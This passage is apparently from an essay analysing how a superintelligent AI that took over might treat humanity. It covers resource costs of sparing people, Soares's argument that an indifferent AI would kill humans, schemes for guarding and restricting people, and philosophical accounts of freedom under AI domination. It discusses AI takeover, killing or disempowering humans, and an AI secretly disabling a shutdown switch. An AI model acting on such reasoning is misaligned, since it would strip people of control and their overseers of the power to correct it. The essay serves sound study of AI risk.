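| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 175,000 | 21 megawatts | 9,200 |
| A billionth | 383,000 | 46 megawatts | 20,000 |

*Human well being and per capita energy use* compared countries on nine measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality and happiness. Eight of them improved steeply as energy use rose, then levelled off somewhere between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person per year. The top of that range is about 2,400 watts, so even the first row, a trillionth of the Sun's output, would give everyone about nineteen times as much. Energy doesn't cure diseases by itself, but an AI that already knew the cures could share them using almost no resources.

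The table also shows that providing for people can take far less sunlight than leaving them alone. The Earth receives more than 450 times as much light as a trillionth of the Sun's output. An AI that set aside only that trillionth for people could darken the planet and keep everybody in bright, well-stocked shelters. They would be rich by present standards but would have lost their world. So being given resources is better than being left alone only if people get both.

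If an AI was already sparing the Earth's sunlight, also giving people a trillionth of the Sun would increase what it gave up by about 0.2%. The calculation is different for an AI that wants the whole reachable universe, because it mainly loses time by sparing the Earth. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that signals from Earth can ever reach about 2 × 10²¹ stars. A trillionth of those is two billion stars, or one for every four people alive. If sparing the Earth delays the AI by a month, also giving people those stars would increase its total loss by only about 6%. Giving them a billionth of the stars, however, would add about sixty times the loss from the delay.

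People couldn't use a billionth of the Sun's output on Earth. The energy would turn into heat and, together with ordinary sunlight, raise the planet's temperature far above the boiling point of water. People would have to use it somewhere else.

### Why an AI might give nothing

A reader of Redwood Research's notes described an AI that spares people but gives them almost nothing else. Suppose it loses 1 point for each living person it kills, gains 10 points from whatever humans would do with a star, and gains 1,000 points from using the star itself. It will give up something to avoid killing eight billion people, but it would lose 990 points for each star it handed over.

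With the reader's numbers, the AI would not accept a month's delay to spare humanity. Sparing everybody is worth eight billion points to it, the same as eight million stars, and the delay would lose it more than ten billion stars. The penalty for each death would have to be over a thousand times larger to justify the delay. But the reader's point still holds, because an AI can be strongly averse to killing people and still have no reason to give them a star.

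Helping people also requires more knowledge than leaving them alone. An AI can leave a valley alone if it knows where the valley is and what would damage it. If it wants to help the residents by building a road, it has to find out whether they want one and whether they would still want it once it brought lorries. A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on life under superintelligent AIs, recalled that Jeff Bezos had Apollo 11's rocket engines raised from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. The public received something valuable but had no say in what it was.

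The people an AI wants to help will also disagree with each other. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that people with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and that some apparently moral disputes are really about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But the essay says humanity is probably not close to agreeing on its deeper values. An AI could hand out malaria drugs without offending many people, but if it built a dam, it would have to favour a village that wanted a reservoir over one that wanted the river.

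An AI that leaves people alone doesn't have to choose between them, but that doesn't make the result fair. If an upstream village is already taking most of the water and the AI stays out of the dispute, the downstream village loses. An AI could avoid many such choices by giving everyone an equal share of resources and letting them decide how to use it.

Finally, people's wants change. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* imagines an AI that governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, even if those values come to fit badly. To avoid this, the AI would have to keep asking people what they want. A superintelligence could easily do so, but it might never bother if it barely cared about people.

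*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful. It argues that once a superintelligence has set aside resources for humanity, it has no reason to manage them badly, since managing them well takes so little extra. One reader objected that this depends on a fragile balance. If AIs valued people slightly less, people would die out, and if AIs valued them slightly more, people would get a real share of power. But the range between those outcomes looks wide, since a month's delay takes one part in 60 billion of everything, and giving people a thousandth would take 60 million times as much. Nobody knows how many possible AIs would fall in that range.

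### Power before wisdom

Soares thinks getting exactly what they asked for could ruin people. If an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on granting wishes, he wrote, perhaps only the most careful and conscientious people would stay alive and well. He compared humanity to teenagers, many of whom have foolish philosophies and might commit themselves to one forever if they had the power. He expects humans who tried to fulfil the wishes of very alien minds would also struggle to give them power and wisdom in the right order.

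The size of the gift matters. An equal share of a billionth of the Sun's output would give each person 46 megawatts, which adds up to the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb about every sixteen days. With 46 kilowatts, that would take more than forty years. Someone would still have to build a weapon to kill people with this energy, but if only one person in a million wanted to use the larger share that way, there would be 8,300 of them.

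An AI could prevent this by keeping people apart. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* considers an AI that does so and then grants each person wishes within an energy budget. Nobody can murder a neighbour, but all except the most cautious and thoughtful people still wreck their own minds or lives. Everyone also loses their neighbours, which most people presumably didn't want.

Christiano replied that a kind agent asks others what they want. He imagined weak but talkative creatures waiting for humans to arrive. One thinks the humans may let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure the humans will force a change on them that is as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second creature was wrong, since most humans would drop any help the creatures hated.

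This addresses the worry about gifts that people soon come to dislike, but it helps less with gifts they go on liking. A lonely man might ask for an artificial companion, enjoy its company more every year, and never tell the AI to stop, even though he reaches sixty without a human friend. But people also slowly ruin themselves with things they buy from each other, and few would want a guardian to forbid all of those things. An AI could start with small gifts and let everyone see how the first people to accept them fared. It could be much stricter about gifts that endanger others.

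But an AI that decides who is wise enough for what has taken on a parent's authority, which it could misuse. In another of the supplement's examples, an AI lets humanity grow and change but puts its "thumb on the scales", so that people gradually become what the AI prefers.

### When a gift interferes

Even a welcome gift can change a community in ways that nobody intended. In 1952 the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp described how steel axes had changed the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of northern Australia. Men had owned the stone axes, and women and children had to borrow them. The men got the stone for the axe heads through trading partners they met at large yearly gatherings. Then missionaries handed out steel axes, including to women and young men. Older men sometimes had to borrow axes from people who used to borrow from them, and men had less reason to attend the gatherings. The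 steel axes saved work, and a woman who no longer had to ask her husband for one may have thought the change overdue. But the gift changed who depended on whom, which the missionaries would not have done if they had stayed away.

Gifts can also leave people unable to manage without the giver. Oil imports are a commercial example of this dependence. According to the Energy Institute, India imported 86% of the oil it used in 2025, Europe 75% and China 73%. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, in late February 2026 showed how exposed such importers were, even though they paid for their oil and could turn to other suppliers. People who relied on a superintelligence for energy would have only one supplier and nothing to offer it in return.

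This dependence gives the giver leverage, even if it never makes a threat. Under Nash's bargaining formula, the farmer who could make $20,000 alone got $60,000 from a deal with the mining company, which could make nothing alone. Suppose the company had first sent the farmer free food for ten years, and the farmer had let the fields go wild. Once the company can stop the deliveries, the farmer would make nothing without a deal, and the same formula gives the farmer only $50,000.

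The leverage a gift creates depends less on its size than on whether the giver can take it back. An AI that supplies a village with electricity can later cut it off, but it can't make the villagers forget how to build solar panels from local materials. A printed recipe for a vaccine could be worth more than a power station and leave people freer. But people can't give knowledge back either, which is a drawback. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also warns against solving so many problems that people have no meaningful challenges left to set themselves. Someone who has spent years on a problem does lose something when an AI solves it, but that seems a poor reason to keep a cure from a sick child.

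### Between restraint and full provision

An AI could help only when people ask. This respects their right to refuse and spares the AI a lot of guessing. The Huni Kuin do something similar when they leave tools and bananas where isolated groups can take or ignore them. With larger requests, the AI has to decide who may ask. A patient can ask for a cure for herself, but a president who asks for a better police force is asking on behalf of people who may dread it. The AI could require the agreement of everyone a request would seriously affect, though one stubborn landowner could then block a flood wall that would protect a whole town.

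An AI could instead help only in emergencies, such as by stopping an asteroid or a pandemic. This would interfere very little with daily life and would remove some of the worst dangers to humanity's survival. But it would do nothing about heart disease, and people might be less careful with dangerous weapons if they expected to be rescued.

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises two arrangements from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. A "gatekeeper" AI interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, but in Tegmark's version this holds back technological progress forever. A "protector god" makes people as happy as it can while preserving their feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. It is much more generous than the gatekeeper, but people can't refuse help they don't know about, so they have less control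 than they feel they have.

A one-time grant would limit the giver's leverage. The AI could hand over cures, along with machines that people knew how to repair, and then leave. But it would have to give everything before it saw how people used any of it, which is what Soares fears. The first generation might also waste what later ones needed. Releasing the grant in stages would help, but whoever held the rest in the meantime would have leverage.

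The remaining option is a guaranteed share of property with no conditions, such as a trillionth of the Sun's output for as long as it shines. The AI would not judge how people used it, and people would not have to please the AI to keep it. But if the population grew by 1% a year, each person's part would fall from 46 kilowatts to 2.4 in about 300 years. A share a thousand times larger would postpone that by only another 700 years. People would eventually have to limit their numbers or live on less. Guaranteeing a fixed amount per person instead would commit the AI to giving more without end, and an AI that cared only slightly would be unlikely to agree.

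The harder problem is whether the guarantee would hold. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that superintelligence will sweep away all existing structures, so it makes no sense to expect today's property rights to survive. One reader thought their survival was still one possibility worth considering, unless the AI was misaligned, in which case nobody would get anything. Others have argued that even selfish AIs would respect human property, because each AI would want protection from theft by the others. Similarly, well-run countries don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would worry that theirs might be taken next. But AIs that could reliably tell themselves apart from humans might rob the humans and still trust each other, much as European empires often respected each other's titles to land they had taken from someone else.

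If the guarantee did hold, people who wanted only to be left alone could leave their share unused, but their neighbours' choices would still affect them. For example, a village that turned down the machines might be across the river from one that accepted them, and its children would see the other village's hospital lights. An AI that wanted to respect both villages could keep the unused share for any child who later decided to move to the other village.

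## Could humans be left alone without being watched?

A village that turned down an AI's machines could still build its own, possibly including a second superintelligence. An AI that never coerced anyone would have to let the villagers finish building it.

Soares thinks an AI that didn't care about people would avoid this problem by killing them. His argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* goes like this:

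1. People who have built one superintelligence can build another unless something stops them.
2. People by themselves may be no match for the first superintelligence, but the next one they build might be.
3. Killing people is easier than guarding against them. To guard against them, the AI would have to make everything it owned safe from whatever they built next, or else watch them closely enough to stop them while they tried to outwit the watchers.
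4. An indifferent AI deals with a threat in the easiest way.
5. Therefore an indifferent AI would kill people.

He adds that it would want to do this early, even before it had a better use for their atoms.

One reader doubted the second premise, arguing that a superintelligence can build new superintelligences far better than people can, so it should worry more about whether its own successors will share its goals. Another reader pointed out that it could worry about both. The first answered that a human-built rival would matter only if AIs quickly became superintelligent and then reached a limit on their abilities, so that latecomers could catch up. Otherwise, the first reader argued, people would be a threat only during the transition, before the AI was fully in control.

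The first reader is probably right that people couldn't win a contest they entered years late, but Soares's argument doesn't require them to win. A commenter on Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, an essay on how AI might come to take over, raised the same issue, noting that the argument works if the AI would lose notably more from the threat than from killing everyone. The commenter was confident that an army of a billion would barely notice an army of a hundred, but less confident that an AI with a trillion times more computing power would barely notice a smaller AI.

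The comparison changes if the AI cares a little. Let c be the largest share of its long-run resources that it would give up to spare people, g the share it would spend on guards, and k the share it would spend on killing everyone. Let p be the chance that people ruin all its plans in spite of the guards. Leaving aside the cost of keeping the Earth habitable, the AI spares people if:

c > g + p − k

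An indifferent AI would give up nothing to keep people alive (c is zero), so it kills them if guarding them is even slightly more trouble than killing them. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources can tolerate much more trouble. Christiano guessed that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on guarding humans and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from them. On those figures, the AI should worry more about how often the guards fail than about the resources they use. If it would give up only a trillionth, it would need the chance of ruin to be below one in a trillion.

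### Guards for eight billion people

The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Soares that an AI could keep several superintelligent police for every human. He thought they would use little energy compared with what human bodies need, and that the AI would only be copying defences it already had everywhere else. The police could also look after people's habitat and run the local machinery.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a guard could run on the same power, five guards would use about as much as the body of the person they were guarding, and five for every person would take about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. If superintelligent guards needed a thousand times as much, they would still use only about two parts in a trillion, though their heat would eventually warm the Earth by roughly 1°C unless they did most of their computing in space. *Permanent Disempowerment is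 the Baseline* similarly argues that an AI with a strong enough lead could keep humanity both safe and harmless using a fraction of the resources already set aside for humanity.

An AI might not have that lead at first. Five guards per person would require more than 40 billion machines, which it could hardly build in the weeks after a takeover. Redwood Research warns that an AI that had won most but not all power might still be slightly threatened by humans, and could improve its chances of keeping power by killing most of them. A very slight wish to keep people alive probably wouldn't prevent this. Soares's third premise is therefore most plausible just after a takeover, and Shulman's reply becomes more convincing with time.

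In the discussion beneath Cotra's essay, one participant pictured the guards as small drones that watch each person continually, restrain any dangerous act, and put controls into every computer and robot. People could otherwise live with great wealth and advanced technology. Another participant worried that the drones might eventually fail. Life in this universe might last 10³⁶ years, which seemed long enough for someone as gifted as the mathematician Ramanujan to work out in his head how to build a powerful AI, share the idea, and find somewhere to run it that the drones had overlooked.

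Such a genius would still need hardware, and the drones could watch for that without reading anyone's mind. But the worry about time is reasonable. To keep the total chance of an escape below one in a billion over the billion years or so that the Earth may stay habitable, the guards' chance of failing each year would have to be below one in 10¹⁸. Later escapes would probably matter less, because by then the AI would have spread to other stars and have much more to fight with.

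### What people might have to give up

An AI that cared enough to spare people, but not enough to risk its own destruction, would probably restrain them. Restraint is coercion, so an AI that began with pure non-interference would have an ongoing reason to abandon it. The exception is an AI so far ahead that nothing people built could threaten it. One commenter on Cotra's essay thought such an AI wouldn't even have to stop people from building computers, because it could easily defeat any AI they trained with the computing power available on Earth.

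Soares mentioned a future in which humanity is confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level", which he considered unlikely. Shulman answered that people might get only a small share of resources, but that an AI could spare them both the confinement and the low technology at little cost. The restrictions might fall anywhere between a light version and a heavy one:

| Activity | Light version | Heavy version |
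|---|---|---|
| AI research | No very large training runs, and no work on making AI much more capable | None at all |
| Computers | Guards inspect the large data centres | Nothing more powerful than a pocket calculator |
| Biology | No engineered plagues | No genetics, in case people engineer much cleverer children |
| Physics | No experiments that could do damage far beyond the Earth | No particle accelerators or nuclear reactors |
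| Space travel | People may leave the solar system with guards on board | Nobody leaves the Earth |

The physics row covers dangers such as *vacuum collapse*, a hypothetical event in which space would change to a lower-energy state. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether people could ever trigger one, but even an AI that had filled a galaxy might worry about it, since its size would not protect it.

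Some people already want something close to the light version for AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research. People would keep today's safe uses of AI. Because the countries don't trust each other, the plan relies heavily on verification, so it too involves much watching.

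A limit on size alone might not work for long. A reader of Soares's essay pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain ran on roughly 20 watts. If engineers could match that efficiency, a million such minds would need 20 megawatts, at an electricity cost of around $1,000 an hour. Many data centres already use more power than that. As methods improved, the AI would have to keep lowering the limit or watch what people did with smaller machines.

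The heavy version needs much less watching. An AI might have to guard every laboratory in a modern city, but it could check on a village without electricity once a year. Another reader of Soares's essay suggested that destroying human technology would be easier than killing everybody, since eight billion cavemen would be unlikely to build a rival soon. The reader also noted that most of those people depend on global supply chains to stay alive. An AI that chose the easiest safe option short of killing people directly might therefore still cause billions of deaths. If it cared a little more, it could close only the few factories that make advanced chips, though people would lose their medical scanners and weather forecasts as the old chips wore out.

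### Is it self-defence?

If your neighbour is building a bomb that could flatten the street, you may stop him, even if you have to enter his shed, because the explosion would reach beyond his property. An AI that respected boundaries could give the same reason for stopping people from building another superintelligence that might destroy it.

People rely on this reasoning too. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another part of the supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky hope for a future full of strange minds. They think it might one day be worth creating some that don't value variety or other beings, but only with guardrails to keep them from killing their neighbours. They call this a "cosmic paradox of tolerance", because anyone who wants many kinds of civilisation to flourish can't hand control to a mind that would wipe out the rest. If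 people may put guardrails on such a mind, an AI may presumably put guardrails on people who are about to create one.

This justifies much less than the heavy version. You may take away your neighbour's bomb, but not close his kitchen because he could mix explosives in it. Force is also harder to justify against a threat that doesn't exist yet. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished reactor near Baghdad because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Israel could at least argue that it might not get another chance. An AI with a guard in every laboratory could wait until somebody began to build a dangerous rival, so it would have less excuse for banning research that might lead to one. Close watching and strict bans can partly replace each other, and people might disagree about which they minded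 more.

How the AI came to power also matters. A burglar who has moved into a house can't plead self-defence when the owner tries to get back in. After a takeover, people who built a rival AI might be trying to recover what the first AI took from them, and the threat to its rule would not be a good enough reason to stop them. If the rival was likely to kill everyone, though, the first AI would be right to stop it, whatever its own record. But the same laboratory could produce either kind of rival, and the AI judging which kind it was would benefit from finding it dangerous.

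### Would the ban have to last forever?

Several proposals treat a ban on superintelligence as temporary. Scher and colleagues want their ban to last until people can develop AI without the risks. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes people using an AI they control to enforce a moratorium on rivals, with as little force as possible. They then use that AI to work out how to give a superintelligence good values, and launch one. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that the first highly capable AIs might impose a pause themselves, perhaps for decades, because a superintelligence that nobody knew how to align would endanger them too. A reader thought this unlikely, since an AI might not care enough about its present values to protect them from a smarter successor with different ones.

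A misaligned superintelligence would have a different reason to lift its ban, namely that human-built AI was no longer a danger to *it*. That might happen fairly soon. An AI that used the Sun's whole output would have about two billion times as much energy as people could get from all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It could then relax the rules on computers and AI research, though perhaps never the rule against experiments that could cause vacuum collapse.

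But an AI that cared only slightly might not bother to reconsider. It would gain nothing from lifting a ban, and even a tiny risk would be a reason to keep it. People would be better off if the AI set an end date at the start, or named a level of power at which it would end the restrictions.

### Guarding people from other AIs

Suppose instead that the first superintelligence had no fear of rivals and let people do as they liked. They might then build a second superintelligence that didn't care about them, and it might kill them. Strict non-interference would require the first AI to let this happen. The light version would protect people from this mistake, and many of them would probably support it.

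AIs that people had no part in making could also endanger them, since one AI's decision to leave people alone doesn't stop the others from interfering. To protect people, that AI would have to bargain or fight on their behalf, much as state agents and Indigenous patrols keep loggers away from isolated peoples.

Protecting people from other AIs would be harder than policing people, because the guards would have to hold off other superintelligences, though they might not need to match a rival's full strength. A rival that already controlled most of the Sun's light would gain less than a billionth more by taking the Earth's share, so the guards would only have to make it lose more than that in the attempt. This wouldn't deter a rival that wanted the Earth in particular, or one in an early race where a few days' lead could win it a large part of the universe.

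A hostile AI could also avoid the guards by working through people. It could pay somebody to run a copy of it in a basement, or persuade a government that it was an ally. To prevent this, the protecting AI would have to inspect human computers even if it did not fear anything people could build by themselves.

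## Would people left alone by a superintelligence be free?

A superintelligence might guard people so lightly that most never noticed. They would choose their own work, argue over their own laws and hear nothing from the AI for years at a time. They would be free under one well-known account of freedom but not under another.

### Doors and doorkeepers

In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described *negative liberty*, which people have to the extent that others don't interfere with what they could otherwise do. It doesn't depend on who governs, so someone could have a good deal of it under a dictator who seldom interfered.

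People left alone would be largely free in the sense philosophers call negative liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains that most philosophers who use this idea count only obstacles that other agents create. If a snowdrift blocks your door, you are unable to leave, but you are unfree to leave only if somebody has locked you in. So an AI that declined to cure a disease would not make anyone less free. It would make people less free if it banned them from building advanced AI, or if it took every other galaxy, because they could then never settle one. This is true even though few people want to settle a galaxy, because if freedom meant only being able to do what you want, a slave could become free by giving up wanting things.

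The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks Berlin's measure misses what is wrong with slavery. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defends an older idea of freedom as *non-domination*. One agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, which means roughly that the other has no control over how it uses this power. For Pettit, freedom requires open doors and also, in a line that *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes, "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less with impunity.

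His usual example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds that such a slave might learn to read his master's moods, keep him pleased and suffer less interference every year. By Berlin's measure the slave would be getting freer, which republicans find absurd.

The same article describes a colony that an empire governs without consulting the colonists but rarely interferes with. The colonists rebel and win, and their new government passes more laws than the empire ever did. They now have less negative liberty, yet most people would say they have become free. In 1769 the English writer Joseph Priestley said much the same of Britain's lightly governed American colonies, arguing that if the people of England could make the colonists pay one penny, they could make them pay their last.

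| Who | Negative liberty | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|
| Slaves of a master who rarely interferes | Largely free | Unfree |
| A colony that its empire neglects | Largely free | Unfree |
| The same colony, governing itself with more laws | Less free than before | Free, if the citizens control their government |
| People whose lives follow detailed rules that nobody can bend | Hardly free | Free |
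| People whom a superintelligence leaves alone | Largely free | Unfree |

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account to superintelligence. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that once computers got control, people would survive only if the computers allowed it and might, with luck, become their pets. Sparrow answers that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs pander to us, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it would react. They would also fail Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without bowing and scraping.

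People left alone by a superintelligent AI would not be much like pets, since nobody would feed or train them. They might also have less reason to flatter the AI. A slave flatters his master because his treatment depends on the master's mood, but people would gain nothing by flattering an AI that stayed away whatever they said about it. They would have to be sure that it would stay away, though, and they could judge that only from its past behaviour.

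### Is unused power just a risk?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think negative liberty can explain what is wrong with having a kindly master. In their view, your freedom depends partly on how likely others are to stop you if you try something. A slave runs a higher risk of interference than a free person, even when his master is kind. Your freedom also depends on which actions you can combine. A slave who can either speak his mind or keep his cottage, but not both, is less free than someone who can do both.

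On this view, people's freedom under a superintelligence depends on how reliably it leaves them alone. If the chance of it turning on them were one in a million each year, someone who lived 80 years would have about a 1-in-12,500 chance of seeing it happen. Carter and Kramer could call that person very free. If the yearly chance were one in a hundred, the same person would probably see it happen, and would be much less free even in the years before it did.

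Pettit replies that a low probability of interference is not enough. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about people's power to override an AI, cites his contrast between people who escape interference only because the powerful happen to like them and people whom the powerful could hardly harm even if they tried. A husband who would never stop his wife from working still dominates her if law and custom would let him do it, so a republican would change the law rather than rely on the husband's goodwill.

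But nobody is completely invulnerable. A stranger could stab you in the street this afternoon. Republicans therefore say that you are free if others can't interfere with you *with impunity*. This is a reasonable answer in the stranger's case, because the police would go after him, but nobody could punish a superintelligence.

Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett proposed in 2019 that a power dominates people only if they can't safely ignore it. Suppose everyone learned for certain that a particular husband would never interfere with his wife. In a society that expects husbands to rule, employers who had held back because of him might start offering her jobs. In a society where nobody expects husbands to interfere, the news would change nothing, so she was already free.

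Suppose an AI has just taken over, and people learn for certain that it will never harm them. They might then have children they had been afraid to have. By this test, the AI had been dominating them, because the news changed what they did. After a thousand uneventful years, the same news might change nothing, so their descendants would count as free even though the AI was as powerful as ever. Critics object that a power people can safely ignore is just one that is very unlikely to be used. The thousand-year case supports them, since only people's confidence has changed.

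### Are people dominated already?

The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that nobody can achieve republican freedom, because some group acting together could overcome even the most powerful person. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, countless possible groups already dominate everyone. Lovett and Pettit answered that a group dominates people only if its members know each other's intentions and have an obvious way to act together. Simpson replied that too many groups still meet these conditions, and a national army seems to be one of them.

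If Simpson is right, a takeover would not end a freedom that people now have. It would still remove a protection, because a human group depends on members who can refuse to take part, while a superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's cooperation. In August 1991, for example, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, and the unit's officers refused.

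Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), thinks people object to inferiority, meaning being set beneath another person in a lasting hierarchy, and doubts that they really object to unused power. His view explains the slave's complaint without implying that every passer-by who could stab you wrongs you. Its implications for AI are less clear. Nobody feels humiliated by a volcano, even one that could destroy their village. If a superintelligence were more like a volcano than a lord, living beside it might be dangerous but not degrading.

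Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, applies Sparrow's argument to God. A perfectly good God could interfere in anybody's life, and nobody could overthrow God. If that is enough to make people unfree, people who value freedom should hope that God doesn't exist and that there are no kind, vastly more advanced aliens. Luck finds the hope about aliens suspect. A determined republican could accept both conclusions, though, and some atheists have said they would hate to live under a God they could never escape.

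Luck suggests that people should want to be "optimally" free, which leaves room for an agent that interferes only when it is right to do so. Suppose humans grew decadent and set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might rival them. It would be better to have an AI that could stop them, even though that AI would dominate humans. The argument is persuasive in this case, but it justifies only an AI with very good judgement, and Luck isn't confident that a superintelligence would have it. An AI that had seized power for its own purposes would be unlikely to have such judgement.

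### What could check a superintelligence?

Pettit doesn't object to all power over others. In one of his examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can keep her from having a drink, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can get the key back.

It would be hard to have a similar arrangement with a superintelligence. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a much more favourable case than a takeover, where people give an AI a limited role, it tries to do its job, and they have the legal power to dismiss it. Rost thinks it would still dominate them. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governors and replace them. With a superintelligence, these checks would all fail together,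 because each requires overseers who can judge what it is doing. Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, but Rost argues that this remedy "loses its target" when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

The AI's own values might restrain it, since a settled disposition, unlike a whim, lasts when circumstances change. Some republican theorists hold that power isn't arbitrary if effective, publicly known rules reliably control it. An AI whose values made it unable to harm people might meet this standard if people knew this about it. It would not satisfy republicans who think the people affected must control the power themselves.

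Sparrow argues that even an AI with a guaranteed and permanent wish to be friendly would dominate us, since it could still hurt us if it wanted to. To be free, he says, we would need an AI that was incapable of wanting to hurt us, and he doubts that such a machine would count as an agent. Luck answers this doubt well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Sparrow also warns that an AI's fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from our own. That matters less if the AI only stays away, because it then makes fewer decisions about what is good for us.

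For people to be free, the AI's disposition to leave them alone would also have to last. Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a lazy AI might build a tireless successor, because doing so could take the least effort. This is a serious danger if the AI leaves people alone only because it doesn't want much. An AI that wants people to be left alone has a reason to build successors that want the same. People might be unable to tell which kind of AI they were dealing with.

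Several superintelligences might check one another, which Rost thinks any workable arrangement would need. This could protect people if an AI considering an attack on them expected the others to retaliate. But the others would have to care about people or gain something by defending them. Rivals may instead divide what lies between them. Russia, Prussia and Austria each wanted to keep the others from taking all of Poland, so in 1772 they agreed to take a piece each, and by 1795 they had taken the rest.

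A binding commitment also needs something to hold the AI to it. Rome sometimes gave a *dictator* sweeping powers for up to six months. Cincinnatus, whom the Senate appointed in 458 BC to deal with a crisis, did so in sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that a Roman dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. An AI could try to put itself in a similar position by giving people a switch that shuts down its power stations, but they would have to trust that it hadn't secretly disabled the switch. If the switch worked, people would have arbitrary power over the AI. *The Veto Variable* notes that this would itself be domination if the AI were the kind of being that can be wronged in this way.

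The trouble comes from the gap in ability, so the surest check is to keep that gap from growing too wide. OpenAI's leaders similarly said in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They think every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment, as Constantin reported for The Next Web. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do, which Rost's checks require. But if nobody can enforce a lab's promise, it has the same weakness as an AI's promise.

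### Permanent disempowerment

If no such limit holds, people might survive but never regain control. This is *permanent disempowerment*, in which humanity's share of the future stays far below what the AIs keep for themselves. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) treats this as the most likely result of building superintelligence. In the discussion below the essay, its author guessed that humanity had a 2% chance of getting a significant part of the reachable universe, a 20% chance of extinction, and perhaps a 1% chance of a future warped against people's wishes. That leaves roughly a three in four chance of permanent disempowerment.

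One reader objected that people preserved by an AI might end up as brain scans in storage. The author still expected them to live well, because looking after them properly would take the AI very little extra. The AI might deny them direct access to the physical world to prevent them from damaging it, but would not have to alter their minds to stop them from thinking about that world.

Luck notes that Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, has welcomed the prospect of living like a pet whose owners see to its every need. Many people would find that life comfortable, but people who were simply left alone would get no such care. Their private lives could still go very well. Most people spend little time governing, and plenty of subjects of distant emperors have had happy marriages and good harvests.

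Non-domination is also only one good among others. Few people would leave a neglected colony for a republic whose rules, however fairly made, dictated what they ate and when they slept. According to OpenAI's statement, we must preserve individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future. A superintelligence that took over and then left people alone could preserve much of their agency and freedom, at least by Berlin's measure, while ending humanity's control over its future. People might not notice that loss from year to year, but they would if the AI decided to interfere, because they would have no court to appeal to and no way to vote it out.
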